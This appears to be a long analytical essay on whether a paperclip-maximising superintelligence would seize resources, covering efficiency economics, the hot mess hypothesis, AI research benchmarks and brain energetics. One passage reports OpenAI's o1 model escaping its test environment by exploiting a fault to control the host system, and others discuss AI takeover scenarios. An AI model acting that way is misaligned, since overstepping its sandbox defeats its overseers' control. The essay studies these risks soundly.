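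The essay does not say how large the penalty is, and the argument depends heavily on its size. Suppose two agents each start with a kilogram of machinery, and the maximiser's growth rate is 1% lower than its rival's. By the time the rival has doubled 100 times, to nearly two-thirds of the mass of the Sun, the maximiser has doubled 99 times and has half as much. A head start of one doubling would have cancelled the disadvantage. With a 10% penalty, though, the maximiser doubles only 90 times and ends up with about a thousandth of its rival's mass.

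The penalty might be small, because a maximiser could put off making paperclips and spend its early years on science and expansion, as its rival does. The essay concedes that it could do this "for now", but says the question is whether such a motive would survive long reflection and competition. Perhaps it wouldn't, but a goal's accidental origin does not give the agent a reason to drop it, because the agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has.

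The essay treats a different objection as the crux, which is that a machine with a stupid goal may need to win only once. If it becomes powerful enough to suppress all rivals, competition can no longer remove it. The essay answers that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. That is true, but it shows only that the machine would need intelligence, which a paperclip maximiser would want anyway. One reader suggested that selection might instead favour huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly, as it has favoured ants. The author replied that ants are not competing to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change their environment faster than the ants could adapt.

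If the essay is right, paperclips are a less likely final goal, but the agents it expects to replace the maximiser would want even more resources. They would use the stars to become more capable, which requires energy and matter at least as much as making paperclips does. The essay also states explicitly that its argument does not imply these agents would love humans.

### Whether an efficient agent needs less

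If a superintelligence could do with one joule what now takes a million, it might still want humanity's power stations, depending on what it did with the energy it saved. A simple economic model shows the possibilities.

Let *R* be the resources the agent uses and *e* its efficiency, the output it gets from each unit, so that total output is *eR*. Let the value of that output be

(*eR*)^(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*),

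where *s* measures how quickly returns diminish. When *s* is 0, every unit of output adds as much value as the last. When *s* is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists replace it with the logarithm of *eR*, and each doubling of output then adds the same amount. When *s* is 2, value climbs towards a ceiling that it never reaches. Suppose also that each unit of resources costs the agent a fixed amount *c*, in effort, risk or anything else it would rather avoid.

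The agent should keep taking resources until the last unit adds exactly as much value as it costs. Differentiating the value with respect to *R* gives that condition:

*e*^(1 − *s*) × *R*^(−*s*) = *c*

Solving for *R* gives the amount the agent chooses:

*R* = *e*^((1 − *s*)/*s*) × *c*^(−1/*s*)

The table gives the effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency. The last column assumes that the cost of getting resources also falls to a tenth.

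| Returns | Resources chosen | Output | Resources chosen if *c* also falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 10 times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| *s* = 1 | unchanged | 10 times as much | 10 times as much |
| *s* = 2 | 0.32 times as much | 3.2 times as much | unchanged |

Greater efficiency has two opposing effects on how much the agent takes. Each unit of resources produces more, which is a reason to get more of them, but the agent also has more output already, so further output is worth less to it. If value grows with the logarithm of output, the two effects cancel exactly. Treating the effort needed to get each unit as fixed is a simplification, since nearby resources are usually easier to get than distant ones. If that effort rises smoothly as the agent takes more, greater efficiency changes the amount it takes by less, but in the same direction.

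So the objection is right about some agents, most clearly those with a bounded goal. A machine that needs exactly a thousand paperclips and is certain of its count will use a tenth of the energy if it becomes ten times as efficient. An agent with steeply diminishing returns will also cut back, provided that using resources has some downside for it.

That proviso matters because a machine that learns to use energy ten times better may also learn to build solar panels more cheaply. The last column shows that if efficiency and cost improve equally, the agent takes less only when *s* is above 2. If extra resources cost it nothing, it takes everything within reach for any value of *s*, because a little more output is always worth something.

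The paperclip maximiser has an *s* of 0. Each extra unit of resources is worth *e* to it no matter how many it already has, so it takes everything if *e* is greater than *c* and nothing if *e* is smaller. A gain in efficiency can therefore lead it to take resources it previously ignored, such as low-grade ore, but never to give any up.

### The Jevons paradox

The first row of the table has a famous precedent. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's consumption of coal. James Watt's engine did much more work per tonne than Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine. This made steam power cheap enough for uses that had not been worth the fuel before, and total consumption rose. Britain's population and industry were also growing for other reasons, so the engines don't explain the whole increase, but Jevons's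 mechanism is sound, and economists now call it the Jevons paradox.

The mechanism operates when *s* is below 1. A unit of output costs *c*/*e*, so a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts that cost to a tenth. If buyers then want more than ten times as much output, fuel use rises. When *s* is 0.5, they want 100 times as much.

The Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use, often doesn't occur. If a driver's new car goes twice as far on a litre and the driver covers 20% more distance, fuel use falls by 40%. People have only so many hours to spend in cars and only so much food to refrigerate. The paradox also tends not to occur when fuel is a small part of the cost of what it provides. If fuel accounts for a tenth of the cost of running a machine, doubling its fuel efficiency lowers the total cost by only 5%, so its owner has little reason to run it twice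 as much.

Most of these brakes come from human limits that a paperclip maximiser lacks. It would not get bored with paperclips or need somewhere to store them. A shortage of some other input could still limit its use of energy. If it had plenty of electricity but very little iron, a more efficient factory would leave some electricity unused. But by Omohundro's balance principle, it would look for ways to use the spare electricity to get more iron, such as working poorer ores or mining asteroids. It would leave the electricity unused only if none of these would lead to more paperclips overall.

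### Saving energy for a colder universe

An efficient agent might also use very little energy now because it expects to do more with each unit later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies this idea to alien civilisations. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of its surroundings. Space gets colder as the universe expands, so the same store of energy could eventually power many more erasures. The paper estimates that a civilisation that waited for the far future could do about 10³⁰ times as much computation.

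They called the proposal the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy in which some animals pass hot summers. It would help to explain why we see no aliens, since advanced civilisations might be dormant until the universe is colder. A machine that cared mainly about computation would have the same reason to wait. The case for waiting is weaker if the machine wants physical paperclips to last as long as possible, because bending wire does not take 10³⁰ times less energy in the cold, and a paperclip made later has less time to exist.

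In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the physical argument for waiting to compute. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that this disorder must go into the faint background radiation that fills space, whose temperature determines how much energy the erasure takes. But the universe near us is full of orderly matter and energy, which can absorb the disorder directly. Each bit of order used up erases one bit in the computer, and that ratio does not improve as space cools. A civilisation can therefore compute now without losing the enormous gain that Sandberg and colleagues expected from waiting.

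This reply removes the main reason for an efficient agent to stay dormant. Even if the reply were mistaken, an agent that waited would still be a danger to people, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. An agent saving energy for the far future would want to stop that loss as early as it could, and the energy it was trying to save would include the sunlight that now grows crops. Omohundro's reasons for acquiring resources quickly would also still apply, since a rival might otherwise take the resources first.

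## Whether human wastefulness shows that intelligence does not bring efficiency

The case for the second premise has so far been mostly theoretical, and for a long time humanity was the only general intelligence anyone could test it on. People heat empty rooms and throw away food they have paid for. They settle for a house or a job that is good enough, and many turn down promotions and do not want to run anything. The objection is that if the cleverest species on Earth behaves like this, intelligence alone does not make an agent convert resources efficiently.

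These habits count against different parts of the premise. Heating an empty room is evidence that capable agents don't always use resources well. Turning down a promotion wastes nothing, but it is evidence that capable agents don't always want more.

### People as counterexamples to Omohundro

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, used human behaviour to test Omohundro's claim that AI systems would have drives to improve themselves and acquire resources. They distinguished a weak version of the claim, that an AI could develop these drives, from a strong version, that it very likely would. They considered the weak version nearly certain, but found that human behaviour fits the strong version poorly. Few people work at becoming more rational, some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures, and many reject high-powered careers.

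Armstrong and his co-authors said that Omohundro's argument must also assume either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from a large share of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent. The first assumption holds for the paperclip maximiser by definition. For any other machine the question is open. Armstrong and his co-authors found no real evidence in Omohundro's paper to settle it, but they did not conclude that he was wrong.

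They also explained why an agent might prefer not to become a maximiser. A maximiser gives up anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain inside it, so an agent that is unsure how to write down its own values could permanently lose some of them by becoming one. The pressure to change may also be weak. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Even these small losses would be intolerable to a maximiser, but other agents have no reason to mind them so much.

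### Waste by a person's own standards

A commenter on the study objected that many of its examples are not failures to maximise. Someone who gives up a career for more leisure may want leisure. Likewise, spending their savings on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that they never wanted money. The commenter added that people face limits that hardly any AI would, including short lives, shorter productive careers, and a strong preference for benefits that come soon.

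That preference can make apparent waste sensible. Suppose insulating a loft costs $1,000 and saves $100 a year indefinitely. An owner who discounts future money at 5% a year values those savings at $2,000 today, so the insulation is worth buying. At a discount rate of 15%, the savings are worth only $667, and the owner does better to let the heat escape. The commenter thought that people's discount rates are rarely below 5% and often reach double digits. A long-lived machine that valued every year equally would insulate the loft.

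Some human behaviour is wasteful by any standard. Someone who forgets to turn off the heating before a holiday, for example, gets nothing for the money. But forgetfulness comes from limits on human memory and attention. A designed mind need not share those limits and could monitor the heating constantly.

The reply shows only that a machine could lack these limits, so the objection still has some force against predictions about the machines people will actually build. A designer might give a machine similar limits, such as impatience or forgetfulness, by accident or on purpose.

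### Pursuing a goal without maximising it

A machine could also be useful without being a maximiser. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagined a range of systems for keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. At one end is a thermostat, followed by a slightly cleverer one that also opens and closes the windows. Towards the other end is a system that takes every good opportunity to keep the room at that temperature, even buying research and building a vast mining empire.

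Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true utility maximiser. Every physical agent is one, because exact maximisation takes too much computing. A weak pseudo-agent resembles a maximiser even less than a person does. It might consist of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together tidy a house quite reliably. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it would not tend to make itself more coherent unless one of its rules happened to cause that.

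Trying to become more coherent might not work either. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is treating oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. Grace suspects that most repairs would go better, but we can't tell from abstract arguments for coherence how quickly an incoherent agent would improve.

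Customers might prefer weak pseudo-agents. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If extreme maximisers tend to cause ruinous side effects, customers have a reason to choose something milder. Grace concedes that customers care less about harm to other people, so they would probably choose more goal-directed machines than would be best for society.

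The human example does not clearly support either side. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the range towards utility maximisation, yet they seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". A machine would not have to be a perfect maximiser to compete with people for land and energy, since people are not perfect maximisers and still compete with other species for both.

### Easygoing individuals and an expanding species

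In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that human efficiency should be judged across humanity as a whole, not person by person. He accepts that many individuals are easygoing, and that plenty of people were no doubt happy in peasant huts without learning why the stars burn. But over centuries humanity spread across more land, forged stronger metals and worked out how stars burn. Similarly, someone will try to take a billion dollars if a market anomaly makes it available, even though not everyone will pick up a $20 note in the street.

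Long-run energy figures support part of this. Energy use per person rose 4.5-fold between 1800 and 2000, reaching the equivalent of 1.5 tonnes of oil a year, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. The population grew about sixfold over the same period, so total use rose about 27 times. In 2025 the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules), up 1.7% on the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. If growth continued at that rate, human energy use would equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 540 years. This calculation illustrates compound growth and is a poor forecast, but such growth would not require any individual to want nearly that much energy.

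Earlier history fits the claim less well. In the ten thousand years before 1800, energy use per person only doubled or tripled, although people were presumably about as intelligent as they are now. Total use grew mainly because the population grew more than a hundredfold. The rapid rise per person came later, with coal, oil and accumulated knowledge, so intelligence alone was not enough to cause it. A superintelligence, though, would start with the knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect.

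The figures also measure how much energy people acquired, and are weak evidence of how well they used it. Humanity's total of 600 exajoules a year came from billions of people pursuing separate goals, often in competition, rather than from one agent's decision. So it is better evidence about what a large population of competing AI systems might do than about one machine without rivals.

Yudkowsky also replies that nobody has ever credibly offered the universe to people who seem to have no ambition, so their failure to take it is little evidence of whether they would. He thinks some would still do nothing with it, but fewer than their present habits suggest.

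Differences between countries give this reply some support. In 2016 people in the United States and Canada each used about 200,000 kilocalories of energy a day, while people in Africa used 22,000 to 23,000, according to the economic historian Paolo Malanima. Our World in Data's *Energy Production and Consumption* (2020) notes that energy use is rising in many countries where incomes are growing quickly, which suggests that many people use little because they can't afford more, rather than because they are more easily satisfied. But use is falling in many richer countries, particularly those trying to improve their efficiency, so some people who could have more energy seem to manage with less, at least once they already have a lot.

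### Whether anyone would build a lazy machine

Even if lazy superintelligences are possible, Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building one. He argues that if OpenAI's system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI did stop, a competitor would carry on. He expects customers to pay for machines that solve hard problems, such as curing cancer, which he thinks a lazy machine couldn't do. Grace also argues from what customers want, but expects them to avoid machines with damaging side effects.

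Yudkowsky supports this with an incident from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. Testers asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found another fault that gave it control of the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors and try other approaches. The incident is good evidence that such training can produce persistence on a set task, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek more computers or electricity once it had finished.

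Yudkowsky also argues that laziness may be unstable, because building a tireless agent might be the easiest way for a lazy one to meet its goal. An agent that accepts any plan yielding a million paperclips would accept a plan to build a paperclip maximiser. It would also accept a plan to buy a wire-bending machine, which is probably less work. Lazy agents could therefore be dangerous, but the argument does not show that they would usually build a maximiser.

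### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory" of intelligence, in which agents might act less like they are pursuing a single consistent goal as they get smarter. He had the paperclip story in mind. A machine that kept changing its aims and undermining its own plans would be unlikely to cover the Earth with factories.

To test the idea, he recruited scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, living creatures, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a fixed and consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less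 coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several reasons to doubt its results. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. Clever behaviour is also harder to interpret. A crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

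His most important reservation is that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that applies half of its 100 units of ability coherently has an effective ability of 50. If a later version has 10,000 units and applies only 5% of them coherently, its effective ability is 500, which is ten times as much, although the share it wastes has risen from 50% to 95%. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

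Waste increases the resources a machine needs. A machine that uses only a twentieth of its energy productively needs 20 times as much energy as a perfectly efficient one to make the same number of paperclips. Incoherence would protect people only if it stopped the machine from obtaining that energy.

### Measuring incoherence in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements of language models. They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They defined incoherence as variance's share of the total error:

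incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A second model's answers average 1 and have a variance of 9, so its total error is 1 + 9 = 10 and its incoherence is 9/10, or 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly applied the same idea using a version of the formula based on probabilities.

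The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

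The effect of model size was mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though those results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

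*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that these results provide little evidence about superintelligence. Incoherence is measured as a share of error, so it does not show how large the error is. In the example above, the second model is far more incoherent than the first but has a tenth of the error. A rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, because it does the same thing every time. The critique adds that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. A reply on behalf of the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

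One commenter on the critique distinguished between relative and absolute coherence, a distinction that also applies to human wastefulness. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements, and absolute coherence is how much the agent can bring together at all. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. Similarly, a superintelligence could be as disorganised as a large company and still be very good at acquiring land and power stations.

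None of these experiments measured energy or any other physical resource. But Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number averaged. Cutting variance to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many answers and roughly ten times the computing, so an incoherent agent trying to be reliable would have a reason to acquire more computers. Averaging suits actions less well than questions, though, because an agent often can't undo what it has done.

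### Using less computing than human experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared the efficiency of people and AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

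Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little under half the computing time to reach the same score. GPT-4, released in 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability. In this kind of work at least, greater capability has brought greater efficiency, and human performance was not an upper limit.

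The comparison counts only the computing that the experiments used, not the computing a model used to think about them or the energy that kept the human experts alive. This matters because a model can use less computing on experiments by using more to think about them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. Opus 5.5's attempts cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts', but the second figure includes pay at $119 an hour, so it is a poor guide to energy use.

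The models were not better researchers in every respect. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a harder version of four of the problems, with the scoring method hidden, because real research often requires people to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency on those problems fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although the experts had not faced the harder version and the drop was not statistically significant.

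Greater efficiency did not lead the models to leave computing unused either. Each attempt continued until the computing budget or the time limit ran out, so a more efficient model could use the computing it saved for further experiments. Because Jaffe and Sherburn set that rule, the models' behaviour is not evidence of what they would do if they could choose when to stop.

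## How much energy human thought takes, and whether energy limits the optimiser

Jaffe and Sherburn counted the computing that each researcher's experiments used and left out the energy that kept the researcher alive. Adding that energy, or the energy used to train the model, could change the result. The third premise of the paperclip argument, that an optimiser can get far more from energy and matter than people do, depends on choices like these about what to count.

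The choices hardly matter if the output is paperclips. Making a gram of steel, about the weight of a paperclip, takes roughly 20 kilojoules. The average person used 73 gigajoules in 2025, enough to make the steel for more than three million paperclips, but hardly anyone makes paperclips. Thought is harder to compare because people produce a great deal of it and it has no agreed unit.

### Brain, body and everything else

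A human brain uses about 20 watts (20 joules a second), though some estimates are nearer 10. It also needs a body to feed and cool it. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses just under 100 watts on average. People also use energy to heat their homes, drive cars and make fertiliser. The Energy Institute puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 72.93 gigajoules per person, or about 2,300 watts. The same calculation gives about 8,600 watts for the United States and 450 for Africa. These figures cover only commercially traded fuels, so they leave out food and the firewood that people gather.

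Estimates of how much energy human thought takes depend on what is counted. Counting all the energy an average person uses, instead of only the brain's, makes the estimate about 115 times larger.

A narrower estimate counts only the extra energy the brain uses for hard thinking. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed research on the brain's energy use and concluded that effortful tasks take only 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). For a person who would be alive and awake anyway, hard thinking therefore adds only about one watt. But an optimiser willing to cut off that person's food and fuel could put the whole 2,300 watts to another use.

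### Units of thought

One way to measure thought is to count operations per second, as engineers do for computers. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the aestivation paper, compares several estimates for the brain in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. In 1989 Ralph Merkle estimated between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second from the energy that nerve signals use. A later collection of estimates had a median of 10¹⁸, and Sandberg has used figures as high as 10²⁵ to be cautious.

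The Nvidia H100, the chip in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. If a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip, and if it performs 10¹⁸, 35,000 times. Sandberg warns that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

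Even an exact count of operations would not settle the matter, because a computer also has to move information between its parts, which takes time, space and wiring. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore recommends also measuring communication in traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network a computer can follow each second. Both measures also count wasted work as performance, since a badly written program may need a million operations for an answer that a good one gets in a thousand.

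Another approach is to measure how much information people's behaviour carries. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that it carries only about 10 bits a second, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist copying a manuscript types ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded in competitions must first take in about 65 bits by inspecting it. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Most of the other activities they list, from memorising binary digits to recognising objects, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

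At 10 bits a second, each bit takes 2 joules if only the brain is counted, 10 joules for the whole body, and about 230 joules for all the energy an average person uses. The rate covers only what changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister also leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which a rate would be hard to define.

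Bits also do not measure difficulty, which is a bigger weakness here. A mathematician might spend a year on a ten-page proof that a typist could copy in an hour. Both produce the same number of bits, so by this measure the typist is thousands of times more efficient. Completed tasks are a better unit, provided the person and the machine do them equally well.

### One question, answered both ways

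In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (1,224 joules) of electricity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). The estimate predates GPT-5, and the true amount varies with the question.

Suppose a well-informed person could write a 300-word explanation of how vaccines work in ten minutes. The table compares the energy the person would use, at each boundary, with the machine's 1,224 joules. The last column shows how quickly the person would have to finish to use the same amount of energy as the machine.

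| Human energy counted | Power | Energy for ten minutes | Time needed to match the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort of thinking hard | 1 W | 600 J | 20 minutes |
| Brain | 20 W | 12,000 J | 61 seconds |
| Body | 100 W | 60,000 J | 12 seconds |
| Everything, world average | 2,300 W | 1.4 million J | 0.5 seconds |
| Everything, US average | 8,600 W | 5.1 million J | 0.14 seconds |

The person is twice as efficient as the machine if we count only the extra energy that thinking takes. The machine is ten times as efficient if we count all the energy the brain uses, and more than a thousand times as efficient if we count all the energy an average person uses. The result also depends on the question. Somebody who can name the capital of France in two seconds uses 40 joules in the brain and 200 joules across the whole body, far less than the machine uses for an average query.

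The widest boundary is rather unfair to people because it includes the energy used for their holidays and hot water but leaves out the energy used to make the machine's chips and build its data centre. Applying an equally wide boundary to the machine would narrow the gap, though probably not by a factor of a thousand.

Longer tasks can also require energy for experiments. The 40-hour computing limit in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests is equivalent to 28 kilowatt-hours at full power. A researcher's body would use 4 kilowatt-hours over the same period, so the experiments could easily use more energy than the person who designed them. On a full-length attempt, Claude Opus 5.5's more efficient choice of experiments would save about 16 kilowatt-hours. If the model were queried 10,000 times along the way, at 0.34 watt-hours per query, the queries would use 3.4 kilowatt-hours. The real figure could be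 several times higher, because steps in a long agent task often involve much more text than a chat query does. But even if the model used four times as much energy for thinking as the researcher's body, the total energy use, including experiments, would be roughly the same for both.

### The energy it takes to raise a person

None of these figures includes the energy used in training. Altman raised the subject at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about AI's electricity use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, citing 20 years of life, the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a grown person use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

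MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. The technology site Gizmodo accepted that people and their civilisation have used a lot of energy, but disapproved of comparing all of humanity with a young industry and its products.

The arithmetic behind Altman's point about food is sound. Twenty years at 100 watts comes to about 17.5 megawatt-hours. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, that adds 36 watt-hours to a ten-minute answer, more than twice the 17 watt-hours the body uses while writing it, for a total of 53 watt-hours.

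The energy used to train a model can be spread over far more answers than the energy used to raise a person, because one trained model can answer everyone's questions. Suppose training takes 100 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as the food for about 5,700 upbringings. If the model answers a trillion queries before its owner replaces it, training adds only 0.1 watt-hours to each, and the model uses far less energy per query than a person would. If it answers only a billion, training adds 100 watt-hours to each, and the person uses less.

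The evolutionary part of the comparison is much weaker. ChatGPT learned from text that people wrote, so it depends on those 100 billion lives as much as any human writer does, and the energy they used should be counted in both the human and ChatGPT totals.

It is also hard to justify counting the food a child eats as energy spent on training. Parents don't feed children to get questions answered, and a worker whose employer switches to ChatGPT still eats, so the switch increases society's total energy use by the amount the machine uses. The energy that sustains the person is saved only if they die or are never born, which a paperclip maximiser would count as a saving but most people would not.

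### Landauer's bound

If machines already win some of these comparisons, physics may limit how much further they can go. The aestivation hypothesis relied on one such limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit exists because erasure sets a bit that could have been 0 or 1 to 0. This reduces the disorder in the bit, so disorder in the surroundings must rise by at least as much, in the form of heat. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has yet made such reversible computing practical on a useful scale.

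A brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second under Landauer's bound. This is evidence against the highest estimates of the brain's computing power, unless most of the brain's operations erase nothing. In notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan found such limits useful against the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes. But the limits are loose, and the notes compare them to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

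How close the brain comes to Landauer's bound depends on which of its activities count as computing. Sandberg made two estimates. If each of 100 billion neurons fires about once a second and each firing loses one bit, the minimum power is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, and the brain uses almost 70 billion times that. If the detailed chemistry of every synapse (a junction between neurons) also counts, the gap is much smaller. The brain's 20 watts would allow each synapse about 8 million erasures a second, and simulating a synapse in detail would take about 1.2 million operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, the brain uses less than seven times the minimum power. Sandberg's own figure was about 17 times, because he used too low a value for the bound.

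The physicist Jess Riedel considered it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's bound, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). Riedel suggested that some living systems may use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the presumption that evolution has heavily optimised the brain because it uses so much energy. These opinions are compatible, because evolution may have made the brain about as economical as living cells allow while leaving it far less efficient than physics allows.

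### Whether the brain is near the practical limit

Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If so, a machine as clever as a person might come to do vastly more computation with the same power. Jacob Cannell, who works on machine learning and graphics chips, disputed that idea in *Brain Efficiency* and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He thinks the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for a machine of its size and kind.

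Landauer's minimum applies to a bit that ends up wrong half the time or takes forever to switch, and Cannell estimates that a reliable bit needs about 50 times as much energy. He then divides the brain's wiring into pieces about a nanometre long and assumes that a bit uses up to that much energy in each piece it passes through. At an average of 10 bits a second on each wire, the wiring alone needs up to a watt. Synapses need a similar amount. Cannell treats each synapse as multiplying signals by letting charged particles through, and calculates that a fairly precise multiplication needs about 100,000 particles. Together these minimums come to a watt or two at most, and he estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

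On this account, the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. An electronic copy with equally efficient parts would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip matched the brain's raw throughput using about 300 watts, and that such chips could improve at most a hundredfold. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes a million times more efficient within days, and then kills everyone. If chips and brains are both near their limits, most of that million-fold gain is impossible.

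A pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply the way synapses do. Cannell's figure for one multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but the thermodynamic minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32, nearly 20,000 times less. A bit can also move any distance without using energy, as it would on a hard drive drifting through space.

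Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits and lose energy in their wires, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He compared his position to that of someone calculating whether the next nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, who can show that it won't without proving that no future technology could.

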